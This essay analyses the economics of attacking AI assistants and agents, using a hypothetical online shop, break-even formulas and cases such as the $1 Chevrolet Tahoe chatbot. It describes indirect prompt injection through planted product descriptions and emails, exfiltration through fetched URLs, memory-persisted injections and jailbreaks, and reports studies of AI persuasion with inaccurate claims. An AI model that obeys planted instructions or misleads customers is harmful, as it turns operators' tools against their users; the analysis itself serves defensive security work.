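# How attackers' incentives change when AI systems can act

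## Text generators, agents and prompt injection

A hypothetical online shop can offer its customers an AI assistant in two forms. In the simpler form, a customer asks about her late parcel and the assistant writes an answer from the shop's delivery times and refund policy. In the other, she asks the same question, and the assistant opens her record, finds that the courier has lost the parcel and refunds her money. Both assistants can use the same large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a text will continue. The shop has changed only which actions the model's output can trigger.

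The assistant that only answers is a text generator, an AI system that affects the world only through the text it shows a reader. The assistant that can issue a refund is an agent, an AI system that can act through tools. A tool is a function that an agent can call to read from or change another system, such as the shop's order database or payment service.

An attacker who manipulates a text generator usually gains nothing until a reader believes the misleading output and acts on it, whereas manipulating an agent that can issue refunds may get the attacker a refund directly. The value of an attack depends on how much the attacker gains from a success, the share of attempts that succeed, and the effort and money each attempt takes. Giving a model a tool can increase the gain from a success even if the model itself doesn't change.

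### How an agent acts

People have used the word "agent" loosely for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which he settled on after crowdsourcing 211 definitions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers to define agents as AI systems that can work for people independently, but this leaves out the tools, which are the part an attacker cares about.

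*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into six steps, which would run as follows in the shop.

1. The program around the model passes it a system prompt, which the shop's developers wrote, and the customer's message.
2. The program may also fetch reference material, such as the refund policy.
3. The model may write out a plan.
4. The model writes a tool call: the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as an order number.
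5. The program runs that call on the real order system.
6. The result comes back as text, the program adds it to what the model has already read, and the loop returns to step 2. It stops when the task is done.

At step 4 the model writes text, just as a text generator does. Ordinary software then acts on that text, and the model never touches the database itself. A customer who reads a strange sentence may doubt it, but software that receives a well-formed refund request will execute it unless somebody has written a check that stops it.

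Step 6 brings in text that neither the shop nor the customer wrote, such as a courier's note, a seller's product description or a web page. Wang and colleagues class such tool results as untrusted because the agent does not control the systems they come from. They treat the system prompt and the user's message as generally trusted, but a shop that serves the public can't trust the user's message in this way.

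### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it. For example, a customer might attack a shop by typing a message that leads its AI assistant to refund an order that does not qualify.

Prompt injection is indirect when the instructions are in content the model reads. Suppose a shop lets outside sellers write their own product descriptions, and one seller plants instructions in his. When an honest customer asks the shop's AI assistant about the product, the assistant reads the description and follows the seller's instructions, using its access to her account. The seller has then attacked the customer, the shop or both.

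*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection. According to the paper, researchers had until then assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Once applications began to retrieve web pages and emails, an attacker could leave instructions where someone else's system was likely to find them. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and a mock assistant with tools for search, email, an address book and memory.

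Two of those demonstrations show the difference between persuading a reader and using a tool. In the first, planted instructions set Bing Chat to extract the user's real name. In one test session, where the researchers played a journalist, the chat asked about the user's work and the name he wrote under, then urged him to follow a link that contained the name. The attack depended on the user giving his name and clicking the link. In the second, the mock assistant, which had permission to read contacts and send mail, received an email that contained an injection. It read the address book and sent the injection to the contacts in it, so the message spread without anyone having to be persuaded.

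The mock assistant worked on prepared content and could not reach real systems, and the models are long out of date. The Copilot attack also lost much of its effect when the researchers embedded it in larger applications. The paper therefore shows that these routes exist, but not how often attacks along them would succeed. Greshake and colleagues say that injection takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model, which could give attackers "economic and practical incentives". Separate evidence is needed to show how many have acted on those incentives on the open web.

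A jailbreak is a user's request that makes a model produce something its developer has told it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the target is the developer's rules. For example, a customer might jailbreak a shop's AI assistant by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon. The customer takes nothing from the shop by doing this.

The security literature is inconsistent about whether jailbreaks count as prompt injection. NIST, the US standards agency, put them under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his own test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text together. The test helps in estimating an attacker's gain because it directs attention to the application and its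 permissions, whereas a jailbreak concerns what the model will say.

A prompt injection can also contain a jailbreak. In early 2023 Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known kind of jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that the same kind of text worked when it arrived indirectly.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its system prompt, the user's message and the results of its tool calls as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as material to work on.

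Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no equivalent. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant adds a line asking the model for approval, and the model may obey the line instead of assessing the CV.

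Developers put separators between the parts of a prompt, but the separators are only more text, and Wang and colleagues describe how untrusted input can imitate trusted input despite them. Training a model to prioritise its real instructions also helps. David C regards such measures as ways to lower the odds of a successful attack, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the flaw as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He bases this forecast on how the models work, and acknowledges that research on the problem is active.

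A second difficulty, which better separation would not remove, is that useful agents have to act on what they read. If the shop tells its assistant to refund any parcel that the courier reports as lost, an attacker can obtain a refund with a false courier's note that contains no instruction. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They found that many defences look good on existing tests because they suppress the content an agent reads, but do poorly when the task requires the agent to use that content.

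### Credentials, permissions and the confused deputy

To issue a refund, the shop's assistant must give the payment service a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use a system. The permissions attached to the credential determine what the holder can do. For example, they might allow it to issue refunds but not change prices. The payment service checks the credential but doesn't have access to the conversation that led to the request.

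A caretaker who carries the master key to a block of flats is in much the same position. A stranger hands him a note, apparently from the tenant of flat 12, asking him to let the removal men in, and he opens the door. The stranger needed no key of his own, and both the lock and the master key worked properly.

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority to do something that person has no authority to do. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) that kept statistics on its own use. To let it save them, the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name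 of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user presumably had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the permission. The same thing happens when the shop connects its assistant to the payment service. The model is unchanged, but a weakness that could previously lead only to odd answers can now lead to refunds.

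In his diagnosis, the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. He proposed giving it a separate token for each file, called a "capability", which both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. A user who named the billing file would then have to supply his own authority to write to it, and the attempt would fail. David C doubts that this kind of fix carries over fully to AI models, because a model that has blended all its input into one stream cannot reliably distinguish whose wishes a given action serves. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". His rule for judging the damage is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

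### Four direct harms

Greshake and colleagues sorted the threats from indirect injection into six categories, including fraud and manipulated content. Much of what they describe in those two categories depends on a reader trusting a false answer, so a text generator can do it too. An agent adds harms that result directly from a tool call, and these fall into four groups.

The most familiar attack is data theft, which security engineers call exfiltration when data is moved out of a system to someone not entitled to it. In the shop, a planted product description could lead the assistant to look up a customer's address and include it in a message to the seller. The attack can also work without a messaging tool. As Greshake and colleagues pointed out, a request to fetch a web page can carry data in the URL, so a tool that appears only to read web pages can also send data out.

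Destruction includes deleting or corrupting records and using up a system's time or money until the system stops being useful. For example, an assistant with permission to cancel orders can cancel all of them. The attacker gains nothing directly from this, so he needs another motive.

A diverted workflow is a legitimate process that runs to completion but benefits the wrong person. For example, a refund goes to an account the attacker chose, or a purchasing agent picks his product. In an October 2025 post quoted in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described a similar range of attacks, ranging in severity from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to getting it to leak private email or credentials.

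Privilege escalation means gaining permissions the attacker did not start with. Every successful indirect injection loosely fits that definition, since an outsider with no access uses the agent's. The term is more useful when the attacker gains something reusable, such as a staff login. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated lasting control of their mock assistant in two ways. In one, the assistant fetched new commands from a mock attacker's server. In the other, it saved part of an injection to its memory, and the injection took effect again in a later session when the user asked about their last conversation.

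Research has covered these harms unevenly. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 aimed at making a system do or conclude something other than what its owner wanted, four at extracting data and two at making the system unavailable. These figures reflect what academics chose to study by October 2025, so they are poor evidence of what criminals want. Data theft in particular seems underrepresented, given how easily attackers can use stolen data.

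All four harms come from an attacker hijacking someone else's agent. A criminal can also run his own agent, for example to write scam messages or search for weak systems. He pays for it himself, it holds only the credentials he can supply, and it mostly saves him labour. A hijacked agent gives him access that its owner has already paid for and approved. The main subject here is hijacking, so a criminal's own agent matters chiefly where it makes hijacking cheaper. Wang and colleagues list three papers in which one model writes the injections used against another.

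## How to calculate an attacker's expected gain

An attacker pays for every attempt to manipulate an AI system but collects only on the attempts that work. If he can take the prize again and again, as with refunds from a shop, his expected gain is

gain = n × p × V − C − L

Here n is the number of attempts and p is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wants. V is the value per success, measured in money as the attacker's gain or loss rather than the victim's. C is the cost of the whole campaign, including the attacker's time, and L is his expected loss from being caught. The result is an average over many such campaigns, so any single campaign may go better or worse.

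Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even success rate, at which an attack just pays for itself:

break-even p = (C + L) / (n × V)

People who run AI systems seldom know p precisely, but they can often tell whether it's likely to be above or below some threshold, and they can use the break-even rate as that threshold.

### The shop's assistant in both forms

Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 messages, such as product reviews, where the online shop's assistant will read each of them once. The campaign costs him $200, and he runs no risk of being caught, so L is zero. These figures are invented.

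If the assistant only generates text, a successful attack produces an answer that misleads a customer, perhaps by sending her to a fake payment page. Most misled customers will notice something odd or lose interest before paying. If 1% of them pay the attacker $50, each misled customer is worth $0.50 to him on average. If the assistant is an agent, a successful attack gets him a $100 refund.

| | Text generator | Agent |
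|---|---|---|
| Value per success (V) | $0.50 | $100 |
| Break-even success rate | 40% | 0.2% |
| Gain if p is 1% | −$195 | +$800 |

In both columns, a 1% success rate means ten successes, and the attacker's costs are $200. Ten misled customers bring in a total of $5, while ten refunds bring in $1,000. The agent is no easier to fool than the text generator, but an attacker targeting the agent can break even with 1/200 of the success rate.

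The attack's success rate must therefore be very low before the attack becomes unprofitable. Halving p to 0.5% still leaves the attacker with an expected gain of $300. Success rates in tests vary widely with the agent's job. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), profit-seeking injections worked about 56% of the time on airline-support agents and far less often elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that the shop keeps paying. If the staff notice the third false refund and switch the tool off, the attacker collects $300 and makes a profit of only $100. Counting all 1,000 messages without considering when someone would step in will make the estimate too high.

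### A prize the attacker can take only once

Some prizes run out after one success. Suppose a rival would pay $500 for the shop's list of supplier prices. A second copy is worth nothing, so what matters is the chance that at least one attempt works. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n if they are independent, and the expected gain is

gain = [1 − (1 − p)^n] × V − C − L

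At a success rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the campaign costs $200 and the attacker can win a $500 prize only once, the expected gain is about $117. The formula for a repeatable prize would give $300. The error grows with the number of attempts. With 1,000 attempts for the same $200, the repeatable formula gives $4,800, although the attacker can never gain more than $300.

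The break-even rate also changes, to 1 − [1 − (C + L) / V]^(1/n), which is about 0.5% for 100 attempts at the listed prices. If the costs exceed the value of the prize, the attacker can't break even at any success rate.

The 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts assumes that each attempt independently has a 1% chance. Suppose instead that 1% is an average over many shops, and that a certain message always works on the assistant at one shop in a hundred and never works on the rest. Sending that message 100 times to one shop chosen at random then succeeds with probability 1%. Real attempts probably fall between these cases, since a model's answers vary from run to run but a filter that blocks a message once will usually block it again. The formula for a repeatable prize doesn't need this assumption, because the average number of successes is n × p whether or not the attempts are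 independent.

### The expected loss from being caught

The term L comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated offending as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. Becker thought criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives.

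In his model, an offender earns an income Y and faces a probability q of conviction. (Becker wrote p, which here already means the success rate.) The punishment is equivalent to losing an amount of money f. For a prison sentence, f includes lost earnings and the value the offender puts on his freedom. His expected utility, or satisfaction, is

q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. If satisfaction rises in proportion to money, this comes down to Y − q × f, so L is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size.

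Suppose the shop's attacker has a 5% chance of a penalty as bad for him as losing $10,000, so L is $500. The break-even rate for the agent rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, and his gain at a 1% success rate falls from $800 to $300. For the text generator, the break-even rate is 140%, so he would expect a loss even if the attack always succeeded.

A 50% chance of losing $1,000 also makes L equal to $500, but the two threats may not deter the same person equally. Someone who likes risk will prefer the smaller chance of a larger penalty, while someone who dislikes risk will prefer the larger chance of a smaller one. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, which in his model implies that offenders like risk. He cited two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found likelihood to be the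 stronger deterrent. Evidence about burglars and car thieves in the 1960s may not apply to someone attacking a shop's AI assistant from another country, so it's safer to record the probability and the penalty separately than only their product.

Becker also compares crime with other uses of the offender's time, so an attack can make money and still not be worthwhile. If the $800 campaign takes 40 hours that the attacker could have sold for $30 each, he has given up $1,200 to make $800. If C leaves out the value of his time, the attack will look profitable.

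### Why many possible attacks never pay

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet few are harmed in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) try to explain why. They cite estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year, although about 90% in one survey reused passwords. If attackers looked for every user's weakest point, the damage would be far greater.

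They answer that a criminal who attacks a crowd has to make a profit across all his attempts, including the ones that fail. In their example, 1% of a bank's customers use their dog's name as their password, and a script can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. Only one customer in a million meets all three conditions. If her account holds $100, the attacker has to go through a million people to get it. If 100 attackers have the same idea, each gets $1 on average.

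Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected gain as

gain = (1 − s) × (sum over all targets of p × G) − C

where G is what he can extract from a given target, p is his chance of success against that target, and s is the chance that someone else, such as the bank, stops the fraud. If all targets are alike, this is the formula for a repeatable prize with L left out and V reduced by the fraud checks. For example, if the shop's payment provider reverses 60% of false refunds before the attacker can spend them, V falls from $100 to $40 and the break-even rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

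They also point out that an attacker chooses the best attack available to him, so a profitable one may go unused. A bank account that requires a one-time code can be safe because equally valuable accounts without codes are easier to rob. So if the shop's attacker has a positive expected gain, the attack is plausible, but he may have better options.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) adds two costs that are easy to leave out. The first is finding suitable victims. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. The second is turning access into money. Thieves can steal bank passwords cheaply, but banks can reverse most transfers, so the thieves need "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that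 nobody can recall. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, and in Herley's account the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does.

An estimate for the shop is wrong in the same way if it sets V at $100 only because the assistant will issue a refund. The refund has to reach an account that the attacker can use and that doesn't identify him. If he has to give a helper half of it, V is $50.

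This is probably less reassuring for the owner of an agent than for an ordinary internet user. Florêncio and Herley were writing about consumers whom strangers attack in bulk, and they accept that someone who has singled out one target will look for its weakest point. An attacker who finds a public assistant that can issue refunds can try 1,000 times against it, so he doesn't need the average shop to be vulnerable.

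### How language models change which attacks pay

Much of the argument so far depends on effort being expensive. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that effort spent on each victim is rarely worthwhile when most victims have little to take. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models weaken this constraint because they can do work that used to need a person's attention.

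Carlini and colleagues model a money-driven attacker in much the same way as the model above. An attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit (a working way to use the flaw). Software with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than software with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular products. They have also used one crude method on everybody, such as encrypting all of a victim's files and demanding a ransom, because studying each victim took too long. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make it worthwhile to attack obscure software and to tailor attacks to individual victims.

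To test the claim about obscure software, the researchers ran a model over the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as possibly vulnerable. They checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, and they judged such an attack very unlikely to be profitable at that price.

That is $90 per serious flaw, or at least 9 cents per user of the affected extension. The sum is small, so the judgement depends heavily on how little an attacker could make from so few users and on costs not included in the $270, such as checking the model's reports and building the exploit.

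Carlini and colleagues tested tailored theft on half a million old emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data processed them for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords. Language models cost roughly $60 to $100 and could find over 600, with fewer false alarms. The researchers calculated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than $0.40. This is a break-even calculation solved for V instead of p. They warn that the figure doesn't apply to modern mailboxes, because people emailed passwords far more often in 2002.

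In another test, a model used a simulated flaw to operate a bank's website and went through the steps of sending $500, for about $3 in model fees. If those fees were the only cost, an attacker would need only 0.6% of attempts to succeed to break even. But the bank didn't actually have the flaw, and it asked for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient.

The prices in these experiments date from May 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to fall. They noted that one small model found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 did at its launch, for less than a hundredth of the price. A complete run of the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) cost about $0.70. *EvoPoC* (2026) used language models to build exploits for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and every model it tried found more than $86 million of possible revenue in a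 test set. This figure values the exploits under test conditions and doesn't measure how much money an attacker could have kept.

These are mostly cases of criminals using their own models, but cheaper labour also changes the calculation for hijacking someone else's system. If the campaign against the shop cost $2 instead of $200, the break-even rate for the text generator would fall from 40% to 0.4%. At a 1% success rate, the attacker would make $3 on average, which is hardly worthwhile for one shop but might be for 10,000. The same saving would cut the agent's break-even rate to 0.002%.

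A model's errors don't reduce an attacker's expected gain much. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of their revenue.

### The victim's loss is not the attacker's gain

V should be the value of a successful attack to the attacker. It can be tempting to use the victim's loss instead, because a company already has that figure. Suppose an attacker can make the shop's assistant delete its order records, which would cost $50,000 to rebuild. The attacker receives none of that money, so V is zero unless somebody pays him or he wants the damage for its own sake. If V is zero and the campaign costs $200, he can't break even at any success rate. Using $50,000 as V would wrongly suggest that he breaks even at a success rate of 0.4%.

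*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports simulations on past market data in which one false news item caused a trading agent to place about $16,000 of orders. The attacker's estimated profit from trading ahead of those orders was about $10 per agent, so using $16,000 as V would overstate the gain by a factor of about 1,600. The attack could still be attractive because posting one item costs almost nothing and many agents may read the same feed, but an attacker would need about 1,000 such agents to make $10,000.

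An attacker who runs up an operator's bill may gain nothing, because the operator would owe that money to the model's provider. In *Persistent Billable State* (2026), the most expensive attack session cost about $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal session.

A victim's loss can also understate the attacker's gain. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a criminal who sends spam from someone else's computer, which is useful to him but may cost the owner almost nothing. A shop that ranks threats by its own losses could overlook similar misuse of its assistant, even though attackers have a good reason to try it.

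### Attackers who want something other than money

Carlini and colleagues analyze only attackers who want money, but they also describe other motives. Curiosity drove some early attacks on the internet. In 1996 hackers with a political motive rewrote the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". States break into systems to gather intelligence or disable an adversary's infrastructure. Florêncio and Herley likewise leave out revenge, jealousy and the wish for fame.

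If we count only cash, V is zero for all these people, and we would predict that they won't attack. Becker counted an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", which suggests setting V to the most that the attacker would pay for the result. A vandal might give up a few evenings to see the shop's orders vanish. A rival might expect $5,000 in extra sales if the shop's assistant cancelled orders throughout a holiday weekend. A state might spend far more than any thief would to get one customer's address, and L could be close to zero because its hackers may have little fear of prosecution.

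Nobody outside such a group can estimate V reliably. The attacker's cost per success is easier to calculate, and is C / (n × p) if L is zero. *TRACE* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for jailbreaks, dividing the attacker's average spending per target behaviour by the success rate. In the shop example, $200 buys ten successes, so each costs $20. The shop's owner can then ask who would pay $20 to learn a customer's address or cancel their order.

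## What an attacker gains from a system that only writes text

A successful attack on the online shop's assistant was worth only $0.50 on average when the assistant was a text generator. Three things had to happen before the attacker received any money. The assistant had to produce his text, a customer had to believe it, and she had to act on it. The success rate p covers only the production of the text, so belief and action belong in the value per success:

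V = a × R

Here a is the chance that a reader acts on the text, and R is what the attacker receives if the reader does. If 10% of customers believe a fake payment link is real and 10% of those customers pay, then a is 1%.

Depending on what the attacker wants, the reader may not be a customer, and someone other than the reader may pay the attacker.

### False claims

Usually the attacker's money comes from the person who believes the false claim, as when the shop's customer sends $50 to a fake payment page. Sometimes it comes from ordinary sales. Suppose a rival gets the assistant to write that a certain kettle is unsafe. If one in ten customers then buys the rival's kettle, and he makes $4 on each sale, V is $0.40. A customer who buys his kettle gets one that works and may never learn that anyone misled her.

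An attacker can also get the assistant to write him a promise, then demand that the operator keep it. This works only if a member of staff or a judge acts on the promise, in which case the operator pays. People raised this concern when a car dealer's chatbot "agreed" to sell a car for $1.

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed that the chat window of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, ran on ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he asked it for a computer program, got one and posted screenshots. Other people then bargained with it. The Decoder reported that one user got the chatbot to lower the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a weekend at a resort. Another, Chris Bakke, instructed the chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and offered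 $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot replied that the deal was legally binding.

Bakke got no car. The reply was only text, so the dealership's staff would have had to hand over a car, and they had no reason to unless a court forced them. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024), in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts*, see almost no chance of that, because the customer obtained the chatbot's agreement in bad faith and nobody could reasonably think that a chatbot manipulated in this way was still the dealership's approved means of selling cars. They compare the offer to a 1999 case in which a man failed to claim a Harrier jet based on a Pepsi advertisement. Even if the car was worth $60,000 to Bakke and he had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it, V was only 60 cents.

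Honest customers have done better than attackers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight. He claimed it and the airline refused. According to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

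A company may also pay when it could have won in court. The Drive reports that a Toronto BMW dealership's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his used car. A salesperson then called to say the offer was a mistake. The UCDA, an Ontario association of car dealers, thought the dealership had several good defences, including that the customer had made a counteroffer instead of accepting. The dealership honoured the offer anyway, to undo the bad press.

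Neither of these customers had manipulated a chatbot, but an attacker could pretend to be like them. He would have to ask for a promise that an honest person might believe, which rules out a $1 car and keeps R small. He would also have to hide how he got the promise, and the operator may have a log of the conversation. Hinojosa describes a Reddit post from February 2026 about a small British business. A customer spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The shop's ordering system rejected the discount code the chatbot had produced, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story rests on that one post, but if it is accurate, the customer lost the discount because the chatbot couldn't create a valid code.

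### Promotion

An attacker who promotes a product gains only from sales that he wouldn't otherwise have made, so the useful measure is how far an assistant can shift people's choices.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When a search page placed those books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant increase. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of participants in that condition reported noticing any bias.

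Choosing a free book is different from buying one, so the researchers then offered each participant $1 in place of the book. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. About 39 more people in every 100 had chosen a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot than with the search page. If about 35% of them kept it, the chatbot produced roughly 14 extra "sales" per 100 people. A seller who made $2 on each would have a V of about $0.27, and probably less, since turning down a $1 bonus is easier than paying the full price.

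In this experiment the researchers controlled the chatbot's instructions. An outsider who plants text in a product description has to get the model to follow it, and may still have less influence over the conversation than the researchers had. At a success rate of 1% and a V of $0.27, the outsider would need about 74,000 readings to recover the cost of a $200 campaign. A popular shop might provide that many, because one planted description can reach every customer who asks about the product, at no further cost to the seller.

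Promotion also avoids the need for money mules, which limited Herley's bank thieves, because the seller receives an ordinary payment for a sale. This may help explain why legitimate businesses do it. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to plant instructions in the memory of a visitor's assistant, so that the assistant would treat the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If an instruction stays in memory, it can influence many later recommendations, and V is then the total profit from all of them.

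### Embarrassing the operator

The text can embarrass the company that runs the system even if nobody believes it. People shared Bakke's screenshot because a $1 car was absurd. His post drew more than 20 million views, according to Colombia One, and for most pranksters that attention is probably the only reward. A rival might gain some of the dealership's customers, but from a prank that anyone could have played.

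V for a prankster is therefore the value he places on the attention, which could be worth several evenings of his time. He also needs only one good screenshot. Aharon Horwitz, whose company Fullpath supplied the chatbot, told Business Insider that people had been "at it for hours" and that the chatbot had resisted far more often than it had failed. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that it often refused. But if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing an embarrassing answer, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

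A prankster can also forge a screenshot. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* acknowledged that it couldn't prove the chatbot had behaved as the posts showed, because it hadn't seen the replies firsthand. Its own tests about a day later found that chatbots on other dealers' sites refused questions unrelated to cars. Someone who only wants a laugh will not put much effort into a real attack if a forgery works as well, though a real attack is harder for the company to deny.

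Fullpath shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site, and the BMW dealership in Toronto paid to end the embarrassment. A prankster makes no money from losses like these, but an extortionist could, because a company might pay to keep an embarrassing conversation private. R would then be the payment, and a would be the chance that the company pays.

### Forbidden content from a jailbreak

A jailbreaker wants the text for himself and doesn't need to persuade anyone else of it, so *a* is close to 1 if the answer is any good. *R* is what he saves by not having to get the same thing elsewhere.

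White's request to the car dealer's chatbot was a harmless case of this. He got a program from a model that somebody else was paying for, and saved what he would have paid for the same answer from a chatbot of his own. The saving may be larger for forbidden content, but it shrinks quickly if another model will answer more readily or if the content is already on the web. A jailbreaker also has no special reason to target the online shop's assistant. Any other application built on the same model can write the same forbidden text, so he will use whichever is easiest.

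The attacker may still have to persuade people later. If the assistant writes scam messages for him, his income comes from the people who fall for them, and *a* is again the small chance that a stranger pays. If he sells the content, his customer pays him directly. If he wants instructions for a weapon, he may earn nothing, and the harm to other people could be enormous even though the text saved him only a few days of searching. *V* doesn't measure that harm, though a developer has good reason to prevent it.

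### How often readers act

In all of these estimates, a text attack is worth much less than an agent's $100 refund. But the estimates depend on a low value of a, and recent evidence suggests that AI systems can get people to act more often than the 1% in the shop example.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human.

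AI moved opinions further than every group of people the researchers tried:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI beat debaters who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the same AI didn't significantly improve their results. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own. Without that limit, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with it, and conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were barely more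 likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

The fourth experiment measured action. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The AI's increase is close to a direct measurement of a × R, about £0.21 per conversation when the most anyone can give is £1.

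An attacker couldn't count on the same response. The participants had agreed to take part, they had just received the £1 as a bonus, and the money went to a well-known charity. A customer who suddenly sees a request for $50 on an unfamiliar page has more reason to hesitate. The researchers also controlled the whole conversation, whereas someone who hijacks the shop's assistant may control only one answer. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than its persuasiveness.

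In a follow-up in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions among participants who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters to an attacker who wants to change a vote months later, but less to a thief, whose victim has to believe him only until she has paid.

Suppose more persuasive text tripled the share of misled customers who pay the shop's attacker, from 1% to 3%. V would rise from $0.50 to $1.50, and the break-even success rate would fall from 40% to about 13%. Better persuasion alone can't lower that rate to the agent's 0.2%, because even if every misled customer paid, V would be $50 and the break-even rate would be 0.4%.

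An attack on a system that only writes text can be worth as much as an attack on an agent if the potential payoff is large enough. If the reader is an accountant who can send $10,000, and there is a 1% chance that she does, the attack's expected value V is $100, the same as for a refund from the agent. Text attacks can be worth a great deal when one reader has money or access and trusts the system, but they are worth little when they reach many people who each have little to give and some reason to doubt what they read.

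### Readers who do not check

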